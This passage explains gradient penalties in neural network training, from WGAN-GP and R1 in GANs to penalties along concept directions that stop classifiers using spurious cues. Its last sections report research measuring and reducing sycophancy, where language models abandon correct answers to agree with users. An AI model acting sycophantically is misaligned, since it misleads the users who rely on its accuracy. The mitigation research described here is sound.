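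Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) confirmed these problems in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, the paper that introduced the gradient penalty. They trained 12-layer critics with weights clipped at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and in every case the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. A rough calculation shows why. If every weight is 0.01, a layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs multiplies a signal by at most 0.5, and a layer with 200 of each multiplies it by at most 2. Over 12 layers, these factors become about 0.0002 and 4,000.

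Clipping also pushed most weights to the ends of the allowed range, and the critics learned functions that were far too simple. Weight decay and several other restrictions on the weights caused similar problems. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a network's weights controls its slope only loosely. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still gives the same reasons against clipping.

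### The WGAN-GP penalty

A differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 exactly when its gradient is no longer than 1 anywhere. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore penalized the gradient's length directly. Their method, WGAN-GP, trains the critic D to minimize

D(generated) − D(real) + λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

averaged over a batch, with λ = 10. Here ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, and x̂ is a random mixture of a real image and a generated one:

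```
mix = random number between 0 and 1
x_hat = mix * real + (1 - mix) * generated
slope = length(gradient of D(x_hat) with respect to x_hat)
loss = D(generated) - D(real) + 10 * (slope - 1)²
```

The critic gets five updates for every update of the generator.

The Lipschitz limit only requires the gradient's length to be at most 1, but Gulrajani and colleagues chose a target of exactly 1 because of a property of the best critic. Suppose that turning the generated distribution into the real one with the least total movement takes one generated image to a real image 5 units away. They prove that the best critic's scores for these two images differ by exactly 5. The score cannot rise by more than 1 per unit, so it must rise at that rate along the whole line between them. Wherever the critic is differentiable on that line, its gradient has length 1 and points along the line.

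This is also why they apply the penalty on lines between real and generated images. But the program pairs images at random instead of computing the optimal plan, the one with the least total movement, so the proof doesn't cover most of the resulting lines. Take a single input with real data at 0 and 10 and generated data at 1 and 11. The optimal plan moves each generated point one unit to the left. The best critic must have a slope of −1 from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, but it can be flat between 1 and 10. If the program pairs 0 with 11, most of the line between them lies between 1 and 10, where the penalty needlessly discourages a flat critic.

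*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends a one-sided penalty, which penalizes only gradients longer than 1, and reports that it makes training more stable and less dependent on the choice of λ. Gulrajani and colleagues compared this version with the original on 174 network designs. The original scored higher on image quality in 100 cases and the one-sided version in 77 (these counts add up to 177, not 174). The difference was not statistically significant, and they thought the one-sided version was probably better in some settings.

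Another objection is that the penalty leaves large regions unchecked because the mixtures never reach them. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) makes this point and adds that early in training the mixtures can be far from the real data. The same objection applies to gradient penalties on classifiers, although the GAN mixtures at least cover some of the space between examples.

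The critic also cannot use batch normalization, which rescales each hidden value using its mean and variance over the current batch. This makes an image's score depend on the other images in the batch, but the penalty is meant to control the slope of the score with respect to each image separately. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalization, which uses only values from the same image.

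### What WGAN-GP achieved

The main benefit was reliability. Gulrajani and colleagues generated 200 random network designs that varied in depth, width, activation function and normalization. They trained each design on small versions of ImageNet photographs, both as a standard GAN and with WGAN-GP. They rated the results by Inception score, which is high if a standard classifier recognizes the generated images confidently and assigns them to many different classes. The table shows how many of the 200 designs exceeded each score.

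| Inception score | Standard GAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 111 | 198 |
| Above 5 | 42 | 189 |
| Above 7 | 6 | 109 |

A well-tuned standard GAN scored 7.24, so a score above 7 is a demanding test. WGAN-GP's inventors acknowledge that they chose the range of designs to show where it works, which tilts the comparison somewhat in its favour. But that choice can't fully explain a gap as large as 109 to 6.

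With equivalent networks, WGAN-GP produced images about as good as a standard GAN's but took longer to train. Because it trained reliably, the researchers could try larger networks, including what they believed were the first very deep residual networks in a GAN, with 101 layers. On CIFAR-10, their best network reached an Inception score of 7.86 without using class labels, compared with a previous best of 7.72. With labels it scored 8.42, slightly below the best published result of 8.59.

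Their experience with activation functions complicates the account in the previous section. WGAN-GP trained successfully with ReLU, even though ReLU's slope jumps. It failed with ELU, whose slope is continuous but has a kink, and replacing ELU with a very similar smooth function solved the problem. Perhaps ReLU causes less trouble in a critic because the critic's gradient only has to stay near length 1, while a robust classifier has to make its gradient much smaller. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it doesn't explain why ELU failed.

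### How it differs from the penalty of 1992

Double backpropagation penalizes the gradient of the loss, while WGAN-GP penalizes the gradient of the critic's score. A Wasserstein critic's loss on an image is its score with a plus or minus sign, so the two gradients have the same length. This loss has no residual that could shrink to zero, so fitting the examples exactly can't remove the penalty.

A bigger difference is the target for the gradient's length, which is 1 in WGAN-GP rather than zero. For example, a linear critic with weights (2, −1) has a gradient of length √5, or about 2.24. A penalty with a target of zero would shrink both weights towards zero. The WGAN-GP penalty shrinks them only to about (0.89, −0.45), which has the same direction and length 1. If the gradient were shorter than 1, the penalty would make the critic steeper.

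WGAN-GP also needs no label where it measures the gradient. It measures the gradient at a mixture of a real and a generated image, which is neither real nor generated and so has no correct label from which to compute a loss gradient. The calculation is otherwise the same, including the second backward pass.

Gulrajani and colleagues do not seem to have drawn on the earlier work. None of their 32 references is about double backpropagation or tangent propagation, and they derived the penalty from the Lipschitz limit without appealing to smoothness or generalization.

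### A penalty derived from noise

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, kept the original GAN and its cross-entropy loss. They added random noise to the real and generated images to spread out their distributions until they overlapped. Averaging out the noise takes many samples, so they calculated its average effect instead, as Bishop had for ordinary networks. Near the critic's optimum, this effect is again a gradient penalty.

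For noise of variance γ, the penalty is

½γ × [average of (1 − p)²‖∇D‖² over real images + average of p²‖∇D‖² over generated images]

Here D is the critic's logit and p is the probability the critic gives that the image is real. The cross-entropy loss on a real image is −log p, and its input gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇D‖. On a generated image, the loss is −log(1 − p) and its input gradient has length p‖∇D‖. The formula is therefore the double backpropagation penalty of 1992, applied to the critic, with λ = ½γ. In their appendix, Roth and colleagues write it as the squared gradients of the two logarithms. They cite Bishop's paper but not Drucker and Le Cun's.

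With squared error, training with noise penalizes the gradient of the output, so this result may seem surprising. The two penalties agree because the critic is trained on both real and generated images. At an input where a share p of the images are real and the critic's estimate is correct, the average of the two weights is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which gives the same penalty that Bishop found for cross-entropy.

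This penalty fades as a network becomes confident, but that does less harm in a GAN than in a classifier. A successful GAN ends with a critic that gives every image a probability of ½, so both weights are ¼ instead of zero. The penalty can still fade earlier in training if the critic separates real images from generated ones too easily.

Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on a simple problem with seven clusters of points arranged in a circle on a plane in three-dimensional space. Without the penalty, the GAN collapsed in every run after about 50,000 steps. With it, the GAN trained well past 200,000 steps without collapsing. On image datasets, training with the penalty took about 1.4 times as long. This increase is smaller than for a classifier, perhaps because the penalty applies only to the critic and training also updates the generator.

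The generator's objective omits the penalty. The generator and the critic optimize the same formula in opposite directions, so including the penalty would reward the generator for producing images where the critic is steep.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) explained why a target of zero helps by analyzing the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with only two parameters. All the real data are at the point 0. The generator always produces the point θ, and the critic gives an input x the score ψx. The correct solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the critic is flat.

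Training raises the score of the generated point by changing θ and lowers it by changing ψ. Near the solution, the cross-entropy loss changes half as fast as the score, so in very small steps

- θ changes at the rate ½ψ
- ψ changes at the rate −½θ

(Mescheder and colleagues give generated data the higher scores, which reverses both signs but doesn't affect the result.)

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The critic's slope becomes negative, so the generator moves left, towards the data at θ = 0. The slope gets steeper until the generator arrives, when it is −1, so the generator overshoots. The generator continues to θ = −1, turns round and repeats the cycle forever. The quantity θ² + ψ² never changes, so training moves in a circle around the solution.

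A penalty of ½γ times the squared gradient of the score adds a third effect. The gradient is ψ, so ψ now changes at the rate −½θ − γψ. The behaviour near the solution depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of these rates:

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

A negative real part means that training approaches the solution, and an imaginary part means that it circles.

| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
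|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.4i | Spirals in |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Approaches without circling |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Approaches slowly |

With γ = 0.6 and the same starting point, the critic's slope is only −0.19 when the generator first reaches the data. The generator overshoots to about −0.09, and each full turn of the spiral shrinks the remaining distance by more than 99%. Too strong a penalty slows training because the critic stays so flat that the generator receives little signal.

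Practical training takes steps of finite size, and without a penalty these steps move the networks away from the solution. If both networks update at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.1% per step, or by a factor of about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. With the penalty at γ = 0.6, the distance shrinks by about 3% per step.

Adding noise to the data has the same effect as the penalty. In Mescheder and colleagues' formula for noise, a variance of 1.2 gives the eigenvalues −0.3 ± 0.4i, the same ones the penalty gives with γ = 0.6.

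WGAN-GP does not converge on this problem if the critic gets a fixed number of updates for each generator update. Its target of 1 pushes the critic's slope towards 1 or −1 even when the generator is exactly right, and that slope then moves the generator away again. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues more generally that a GAN critic's gradient should be zero once the two distributions match. The proof behind the target of 1 assumes that the optimal transport plan has to move every point, which is no longer true when the distributions match, so the target is reasonable only before then.

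Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice despite this result. They note that the circling occurs only when the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, such as a single point on a line. Earlier work had proved that ordinary GAN training converges when the data fill the space, if it starts close enough to the solution. Photographs probably lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, because almost any random change to a photograph's pixels produces something that doesn't look like a photograph.

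### R1

The analysis led Mescheder and colleagues to two simpler penalties. R1 is ½γ times the average squared gradient of the critic's score on real images, and R2 is the same for generated images. Both leave out the weights in Roth and colleagues' formula, so neither fades when the critic is confident.

| Penalty | Gradient | Target length | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Loss | 0 | Training examples |
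| WGAN-GP | Critic's score | 1 | Mixtures of real and generated images |
| Roth and colleagues | Critic's loss | 0 | Real and generated images |
| R1 | Critic's score | 0 | Real images |
| R2 | Critic's score | 0 | Generated images |

Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either R1 or R2, training converges for more general GANs if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, which is unlikely for photographs, and it doesn't cover training from a random start.

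In tests on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, R1 and R2 did slightly better than both WGAN-GP and no penalty. On images, including all 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, GANs without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, while R1 kept training stable. The image experiments didn't compare R1 with WGAN-GP.

### Applying the penalty on only some steps

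StyleGAN2, a generator known for realistic faces, uses R1 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Karras, Laine and colleagues found in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) that the penalty wasn't needed at every training step. They computed it once every 16 batches and multiplied it by 16 to keep its average strength the same. By Etmann's count for a ten-layer network, a penalty at every step increases the critic's computation by about 150%, so a penalty at one step in 16 adds about 10%.

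Image quality did not suffer. Karras and colleagues measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. FID fell from 4.39 to 4.38 on faces and from 3.04 to 2.83 on cars. Classifier training could use the same trick, but a classifier may need a much stronger penalty, and multiplying a strong penalty by 16 could make training unstable.

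They also added a gradient penalty to the generator, so that a small step in its internal code changes the image by about the same amount everywhere. They compute the gradient of a random combination of the output pixels with respect to the code, using a new combination each time, and penalize the difference between the gradient's length and a running average of past lengths. This resembles Varga and colleagues' penalty on a random sum of logits, except that theirs pushes the gradient's length toward zero. The new penalty made the generator's output change more smoothly. FID improved slightly on faces, from 4.38 to 4.34, but worsened on cars, from 2.83 to 3.43.

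*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a newer loss function doesn't remove the need for a penalty. The paper introduces R3GAN, whose loss depends on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores zero, so this difference is the score of the generated point. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the new loss circles exactly as before, and that with a gradient penalty it converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

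### R1 without second derivatives

Most image and video generators are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. Each step runs a large network, so researchers train these models further to produce an image in one step. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* by turning a trained diffusion model into a GAN. Its generator and critic are transformers with 8 billion parameters each, and together they may have been the largest GAN reported at the time.

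R1 was impractical at this size because it requires differentiating a backward pass, which FlashAttention, FSDP and gradient checkpointing (saving memory by recomputing values instead of storing them) didn't support. The later FlashBoB kernel solves this problem only for attention.

Lin and colleagues replaced R1 with the squared difference between two scores:

λ(D(x) − D(x + noise))²

If the noise is small, the score changes by about the noise times the gradient, so the squared difference averages about the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. They set λ to 100 and describe the noise variance as 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos, which makes this term roughly 1 times the squared gradient length for images and 10 times for videos. The finite-difference version of tangent propagation in the Bell Labs patent works the same way, but in a chosen direction instead of a random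 one.

The noise measures the slope in only one random direction per image. If the critic is nearly linear over that distance, the typical error of a single estimate is about 1.4 times the true value. Averaging over the 9,062 images in each batch reduces the error to about 1.5%, provided the gradients have similar lengths. The noise is also large enough to avoid the rounding problem that very short steps cause in bfloat16, the number format used in this training.

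Without this penalty, the critic's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured plates. With it, the model generated images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and two-second videos in a single step. Human raters preferred the look of its images to that of the original 25-step model's images by 37.2 percentage points, but rated them worse for structure and for how well they matched the prompt. The experiment shows that some penalty is necessary in this setting, but not whether exact R1 would work better, because Lin and colleagues could not run it.

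*SeedVR2* (2025), a system that restores and enlarges low-quality video in one step, uses the same approximation to avoid second derivatives.

### Spectral normalization as a cheaper alternative

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the critic's slope without using its input gradient. *Lipschitz Constrained GANs via Boundedness and Continuity* (2018) describes how the method divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After this division, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the activation functions also have slopes of at most 1, as ReLU does, the whole critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

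This needs no second backward pass, and the limit holds everywhere, while a penalty acts only at the points where the program computes it.

The disadvantage is that the limit may be much stricter than necessary. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a largest singular value of 1, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.1, so the critic's slope is only a tenth of what the Lipschitz limit allows. Training can reduce this gap by rearranging the weights, but a gradient penalty avoids the problem altogether because it measures the slope of the whole network.

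Spectral normalization also doesn't push the critic's slope towards zero when the generator matches the data. The critic in the Dirac-GAN has a single weight, and dividing it by its absolute value always gives 1 or −1, so the critic can never become flat. Larger critics can become flat, but spectral normalization doesn't push them to. Karras and colleagues found that spectral normalization of the generator always worsened FID, but this doesn't show how it would have performed in their critic.

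The extra computation is also a weaker argument against gradient penalties than it used to be. Applying R1 on one step in 16 adds little computation, and the noise approximation avoids second derivatives. Spectral normalization is still attractive when a guaranteed limit matters more than a close fit.

### Does the critic measure the Wasserstein distance?

WGAN-GP was meant to train the generator on the Wasserstein distance, but its penalty discourages steep slopes in the critic without ruling them out. *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) notes that the critic may therefore not satisfy the Lipschitz limit, so its estimate may not even be a lower bound on the distance. It suggests combining the penalty with weight clipping to restore the guarantee.

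A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the real and generated data are single points a distance θ apart and the critic is linear with slope s. Training maximizes sθ − λ(s − 1)², which is largest when s = 1 + θ/(2λ). With λ = 10 and θ = 1, the slope is 1.05 and the estimated distance, sθ, is 5% too high. With the same λ and θ = 20, the slope is 2 and the estimate is 40 instead of 20.

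The critic can also overfit. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the critic's loss on the training digits diverged from its loss on other digits. They conclude that the critic's estimate of the distance becomes inaccurate when this happens. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), Kwon, Kim and colleagues report that standard methods fail to enforce the Lipschitz limit in their experiments. Their method, based on the theory of optimal transport, enforces it effectively, estimates the distance accurately and takes less computation.

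These are good reasons not to read a WGAN-GP critic's loss as a distance. They matter less for generating images, because the generator uses only the direction and size of the critic's gradient. In the two-point example, the slope of 2 still moves the generator in the right direction. Kwon and colleagues describe the images from their more accurate method as competitive rather than better. StyleGAN2 doesn't estimate the Wasserstein distance, and its R1 penalty is meant to keep the critic flat around the real images.

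## Can a network be trained to ignore a concept instead of a distortion?

Tangent propagation penalizes changes in a network's output along chosen directions in input space. The Bell Labs group calculated these directions from formulas for shifts, rotations and other simple distortions, but no such formula exists for the background of a photograph or a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. Later researchers kept the penalty but found the directions by learning them from unlabelled data, having a person mark the irrelevant parts of the input, or taking them from a network's internal values.

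### Directions learned from unlabelled data

In 2011, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, took tangent vectors from the contractive autoencoder, whose encoder is sensitive mainly to the ways the training examples differ. They assumed that the examples of each class lie near a smooth surface, with few examples in the gaps between surfaces. A short step along a surface then usually stays within the class. Training has three stages:

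1. Train a stack of contractive autoencoders without labels.
2. For each training example x, compute the Jacobian of the top layer of the stack and keep its leading singular vectors as tangent vectors.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labels, with a penalty along those directions.

If B(x) is the set of directions kept for x, and J is the Jacobian of the classifier's outputs, the penalty is

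the sum over the directions u in B(x) of ‖Ju‖²

On MNIST, the learned directions mostly resembled small shifts and rotations, which Simard and colleagues had derived by hand. On news articles, the learned directions added or removed related words, a change with no geometric formula.

With 15 directions per image, the network misclassified 0.81% of the MNIST test images, compared with 1.04% for the same pretrained network without the penalty. That is a difference of only 23 images, but the penalty also cut a smaller network's error rate from 4.77% to 3.64% when it was trained with labels for 1,000 digits. Elastic distortions had already given an error rate below 0.81% in 2003, so learned directions were most useful where nobody knew how to design good distortions.

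An autoencoder can find how the examples vary, but not which variations the classifier should ignore. If every seabird in the training set appears over water, unlabelled photographs can't show whether the classifier should ignore the water, so someone has to supply that information.

### Pixels that a person marks as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had a person supply it by marking input values that should not affect the answer. For each example, their penalty is

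λ × the sum over input values d of (A_d × ∂F/∂x_d)²

A_d is 1 if the person marked value d and 0 otherwise. F is the sum of the log probabilities the network predicts for all the classes. Marking a pixel is equivalent to choosing a tangent vector that changes only that pixel. If the person marks every pixel, the penalty covers all input directions, as in double backpropagation.

Unlike the double backpropagation penalty, this one doesn't fade as the classifier becomes confident. With two classes, the gradient of F is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the logit difference, where p is the probability of the right class. At p = 0.99, this multiplier is −0.98, while the multiplier in the loss gradient is only −0.01. This penalty vanishes instead at p = ½, when the classifier gives both classes equal probability.

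Ross and colleagues tested this on digits with a misleading clue. Each training image had a small grey patch in a random corner, whose shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same kind of network reached on normal MNIST.

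Choosing λ is harder than usual here. Designers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on validation images, but if those images contain the same clue, that method favours networks that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

A person may not need to mark many examples. In a simpler task that a network could solve by either of two rules, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) consistently switched the network to the other rule, as long as every batch included marked examples. But marking works only if the unwanted clue occupies particular input values, and some clues, such as excessive agreement, aren't confined to particular words.

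### Directions inside the network

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire look for a direction in the network's internal values that represents the unwanted concept. They split the network at a chosen layer. The part below, the encoder, turns the input into a list of values z, called an activation. The part above, the readout, turns z into a score s, such as the logit for one class. Training then discourages s from changing when z moves in that direction.

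To estimate this direction, they collect examples with and without the concept, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

δ = average of z with the concept − average of z without it

v = δ / ‖δ‖

The basic penalty is the squared directional derivative of the score along v, averaged over the training examples:

λ × average of (∇s·v)²

This is tangent propagation with the activation in place of the input. Fel and colleagues cite the 1991 paper for the requirement that the output stay constant. All the examples share a single v, whereas the tangent vector for a rotation differs for every image.

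Suppose that z has two entries and that an encoder produces these activations for two birds:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| First bird | (1, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Second bird | (−1, 2) | (2, 6) |

The averages are (0, 1) on land and (3, 5) on water, so δ = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The readout s = 2z₁ + z₂ has a directional derivative along v of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which squares to 4. Moving the first bird from land to water raises this score from 2 to 12. The readout s = 4z₁ − 3z₂ has a directional derivative of zero. It gives the first bird 4 and the second bird −10 on either background, so it can tell the birds apart without using the background.

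The penalty acts on the score because, as Fel and colleagues point out, a penalty on the loss gradient would be zero for any readout that fits the training set exactly, even one that uses only the background.

### Seven ways to measure reliance on a concept

Fel and colleagues also try other measures of how strongly the score depends on the concept. Training squares each measure and averages the squares over the examples. The values below are for the readout s = 2z₁ + z₂ and the first bird on water, where the amount of the concept in the activation, z·v, is 5.6.

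| Measure | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s·v | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∇s·v over noisy copies of z | 2 |
| Gradient times input | (∇s·v)(z·v) | 11.2 |
| Integrated gradients | z·v times the average slope as the concept goes from absent to its actual amount | 11.2 |
| Deletion | Fall in the score when z·v becomes zero | 11.2 |
| Noise | Change in the score after a random step along v, here 0.5 | 1 |
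| Shuffle | Change in the score after z takes its amount of the concept from another example, here the first bird on land | −10 |

For the readout s = 4z₁ − 3z₂, all seven values are zero. Fel and colleagues prove that with a linear readout and fixed activations, every measure leads to the same set of solutions, as long as some readout that doesn't use v fits the task as well as any readout can. In a deeper network, the measures can lead to different results.

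### Birds on the wrong background

The bird test uses a version of Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs combined with separate backgrounds. The training set has 2,066 birds, and Fel and colleagues put every land bird on land and every waterbird on water. The background therefore predicts the training labels as well as the bird does. The test set shows each of 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

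Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. To estimate the background direction, the researchers used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labeling which were waterbirds. They then trained all layers of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, with the penalty applied at its last layer.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure, averaged over three runs. Heat maps of which parts of the image affected the score were spread over the background after ordinary training, but concentrated on the bird in a network trained with gradient times input.

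This is strong evidence that the penalty can change which feature a network uses. The extra information came from the 64 pairs, which included birds on the wrong background, a combination absent from the training set. The penalty was effective without class labels for these examples. With the encoder fixed, though, removing the background direction from the activations worked about as well as penalizing it.

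A designer can also apply the penalty only in certain contexts. For images of golf balls, Fel and colleagues trained a readout to rely on the tee when there was one and on the ball otherwise. They multiplied each penalty by 1 in its context and by 0 otherwise. In images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the golf-ball logit by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely only on the ball, hiding the ball lowered the logit by about 50%, and hiding the tee did not lower it.

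### Chest drains in X-rays

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues created an extreme case of this from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, by training on 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither.

They trained a linear readout on a fixed encoder and measured accuracy for all four combinations of lung condition and drain presence. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training on this set and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalizing the drain direction, which they estimated from 600 separate X-rays labeled for drains, closed most of that gap.

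The researchers also tried to find the direction without naming the clue in advance. They took 120 candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, X-rays that highlighted each feature, and it rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading clue. It picked out drains, but also electrodes, image borders and printed text. The researchers used the highest-rated features to sort the 600 X-rays into those with and without misleading clues, and estimated directions from the two groups.

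In several cases, penalizing up to eight of these directions together matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains appear in different places and at different angles.

This result is less certain than the one for birds. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The process was also not fully automatic, because although the language model saw no drain labels, the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to tune the method on validation patients. The experiment shows that the penalty can undo the damage from a misleading clue, but not that it produces a useful diagnostic tool, since even the balanced classifier did poorly on its worst group.

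### Sycophancy in language models

A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures this by telling a model that its correct answers to multiple-choice questions are wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switches to an incorrect answer.

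For OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. In half the data, a large model had written all the chosen responses and a small model all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

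However, very little of the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. This makes sycophancy a hard test, because a designer can't remove it just by deleting bad examples.

Fel and colleagues applied their penalty during DPO. The score s was the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen response than the rejected one. In one run, they estimated the sycophancy direction from 4,706 conversations that the model had produced before DPO. The model gave in to the user in 2,217 of them and kept its correct answer in 2,489. They averaged the activations at layer 17 of 32 over each final reply, then subtracted one group's average from the other's.

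Gradient times input worked best, keeping sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving almost all of DPO's gains on six general benchmarks. The same approach worked on OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 32 billion, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because DPO had increased its sycophancy less.

The noise and shuffle variants reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from DPO, much as a lower learning rate would. Fel and colleagues suspect that these variants need some visible sign of the behaviour in the training data. In the bird test, however, when the penalty acted on an intermediate layer, shuffle did best, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, and gradient times input did worst, with 85.9%. So the best measure for one task may be a poor choice for another.

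The researchers also compared the penalty with several other methods:

- Data filtering removes examples that appear to contain the concept.
- Reward shaping lowers the training reward for responses that appear to contain it.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. As *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains, the model can then attribute the behaviour to the temporary prompt instead of learning it as a general habit.
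- Preventative steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations during training.

The first three were no better than lowering the learning rate. Preventative steering worked better, but not as well as gradient times input. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence had earlier used a different kind of penalty, based on a detector for sycophancy. They present it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) as a general way to reduce unwanted behaviour, but Fel and colleagues list it among approaches that have had little success with sycophancy.

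To find out which layers mattered, Fel and colleagues copied five consecutive layers from a model trained with the penalty into one trained without it. When those layers ended at or just above the penalized layer, copying them reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark scores by no more than 0.6 points. Copying any single layer above the penalized one had no such effect. Unlike the basic gradient penalty in a ReLU network, a penalty on gradient times input can train the lower layers, because z·v depends on them directly.

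### Choosing and updating the direction

The results depend heavily on which direction is used. Instead of subtracting averages, one can take the direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the activation. But the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

Suppose the activation is z = (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n varies for unrelated reasons. The best detector is z₁ − z₂, which equals c exactly, so the probe's direction is (1, −1) before scaling. Changing the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), which is also the difference between the average activations with and without the concept if n is balanced between the two groups. The readout s = z₁ + z₂ has a derivative of zero along the probe's direction, so a penalty on that derivative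 has no effect, even though s rises by 1 when the concept appears. A penalty on the derivative along (1, 0) removes this dependence.

On the bird task with a fixed encoder, penalizing the difference of averages gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalizing a probe's direction at the same strength gave about 80%. However, subtracting averages requires groups that differ mainly in the concept. If most of the photographs with water also contain waterbirds, the difference will include features of the birds, and the penalty will discourage the network from using them.

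It is also hard to check what a direction represents. Fel and colleagues tested several candidate directions for sycophancy by adding them to the model's activations and measuring the effect on its answers. The best one could move the sycophancy rate anywhere between 0% and 90%. But the text that activated this direction most strongly mainly involved formatting and sentence boundaries, so reading it would not have revealed the link to sycophancy.

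When training also changes the encoder, the researchers have to re-estimate the direction because the old one no longer describes the concept accurately. In the main bird experiments, they did this every 100 steps. In a separate test of gradient times input, updating every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update, where it stayed. With longer intervals, accuracy took longer to improve and temporarily fell further after some updates. The right interval depends on how quickly the encoder changes. In the sycophancy experiments, both fixed and updated directions worked.

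Fel and colleagues also report that the penalized concepts largely remained detectable inside the trained networks, though often only with a newly fitted detector.
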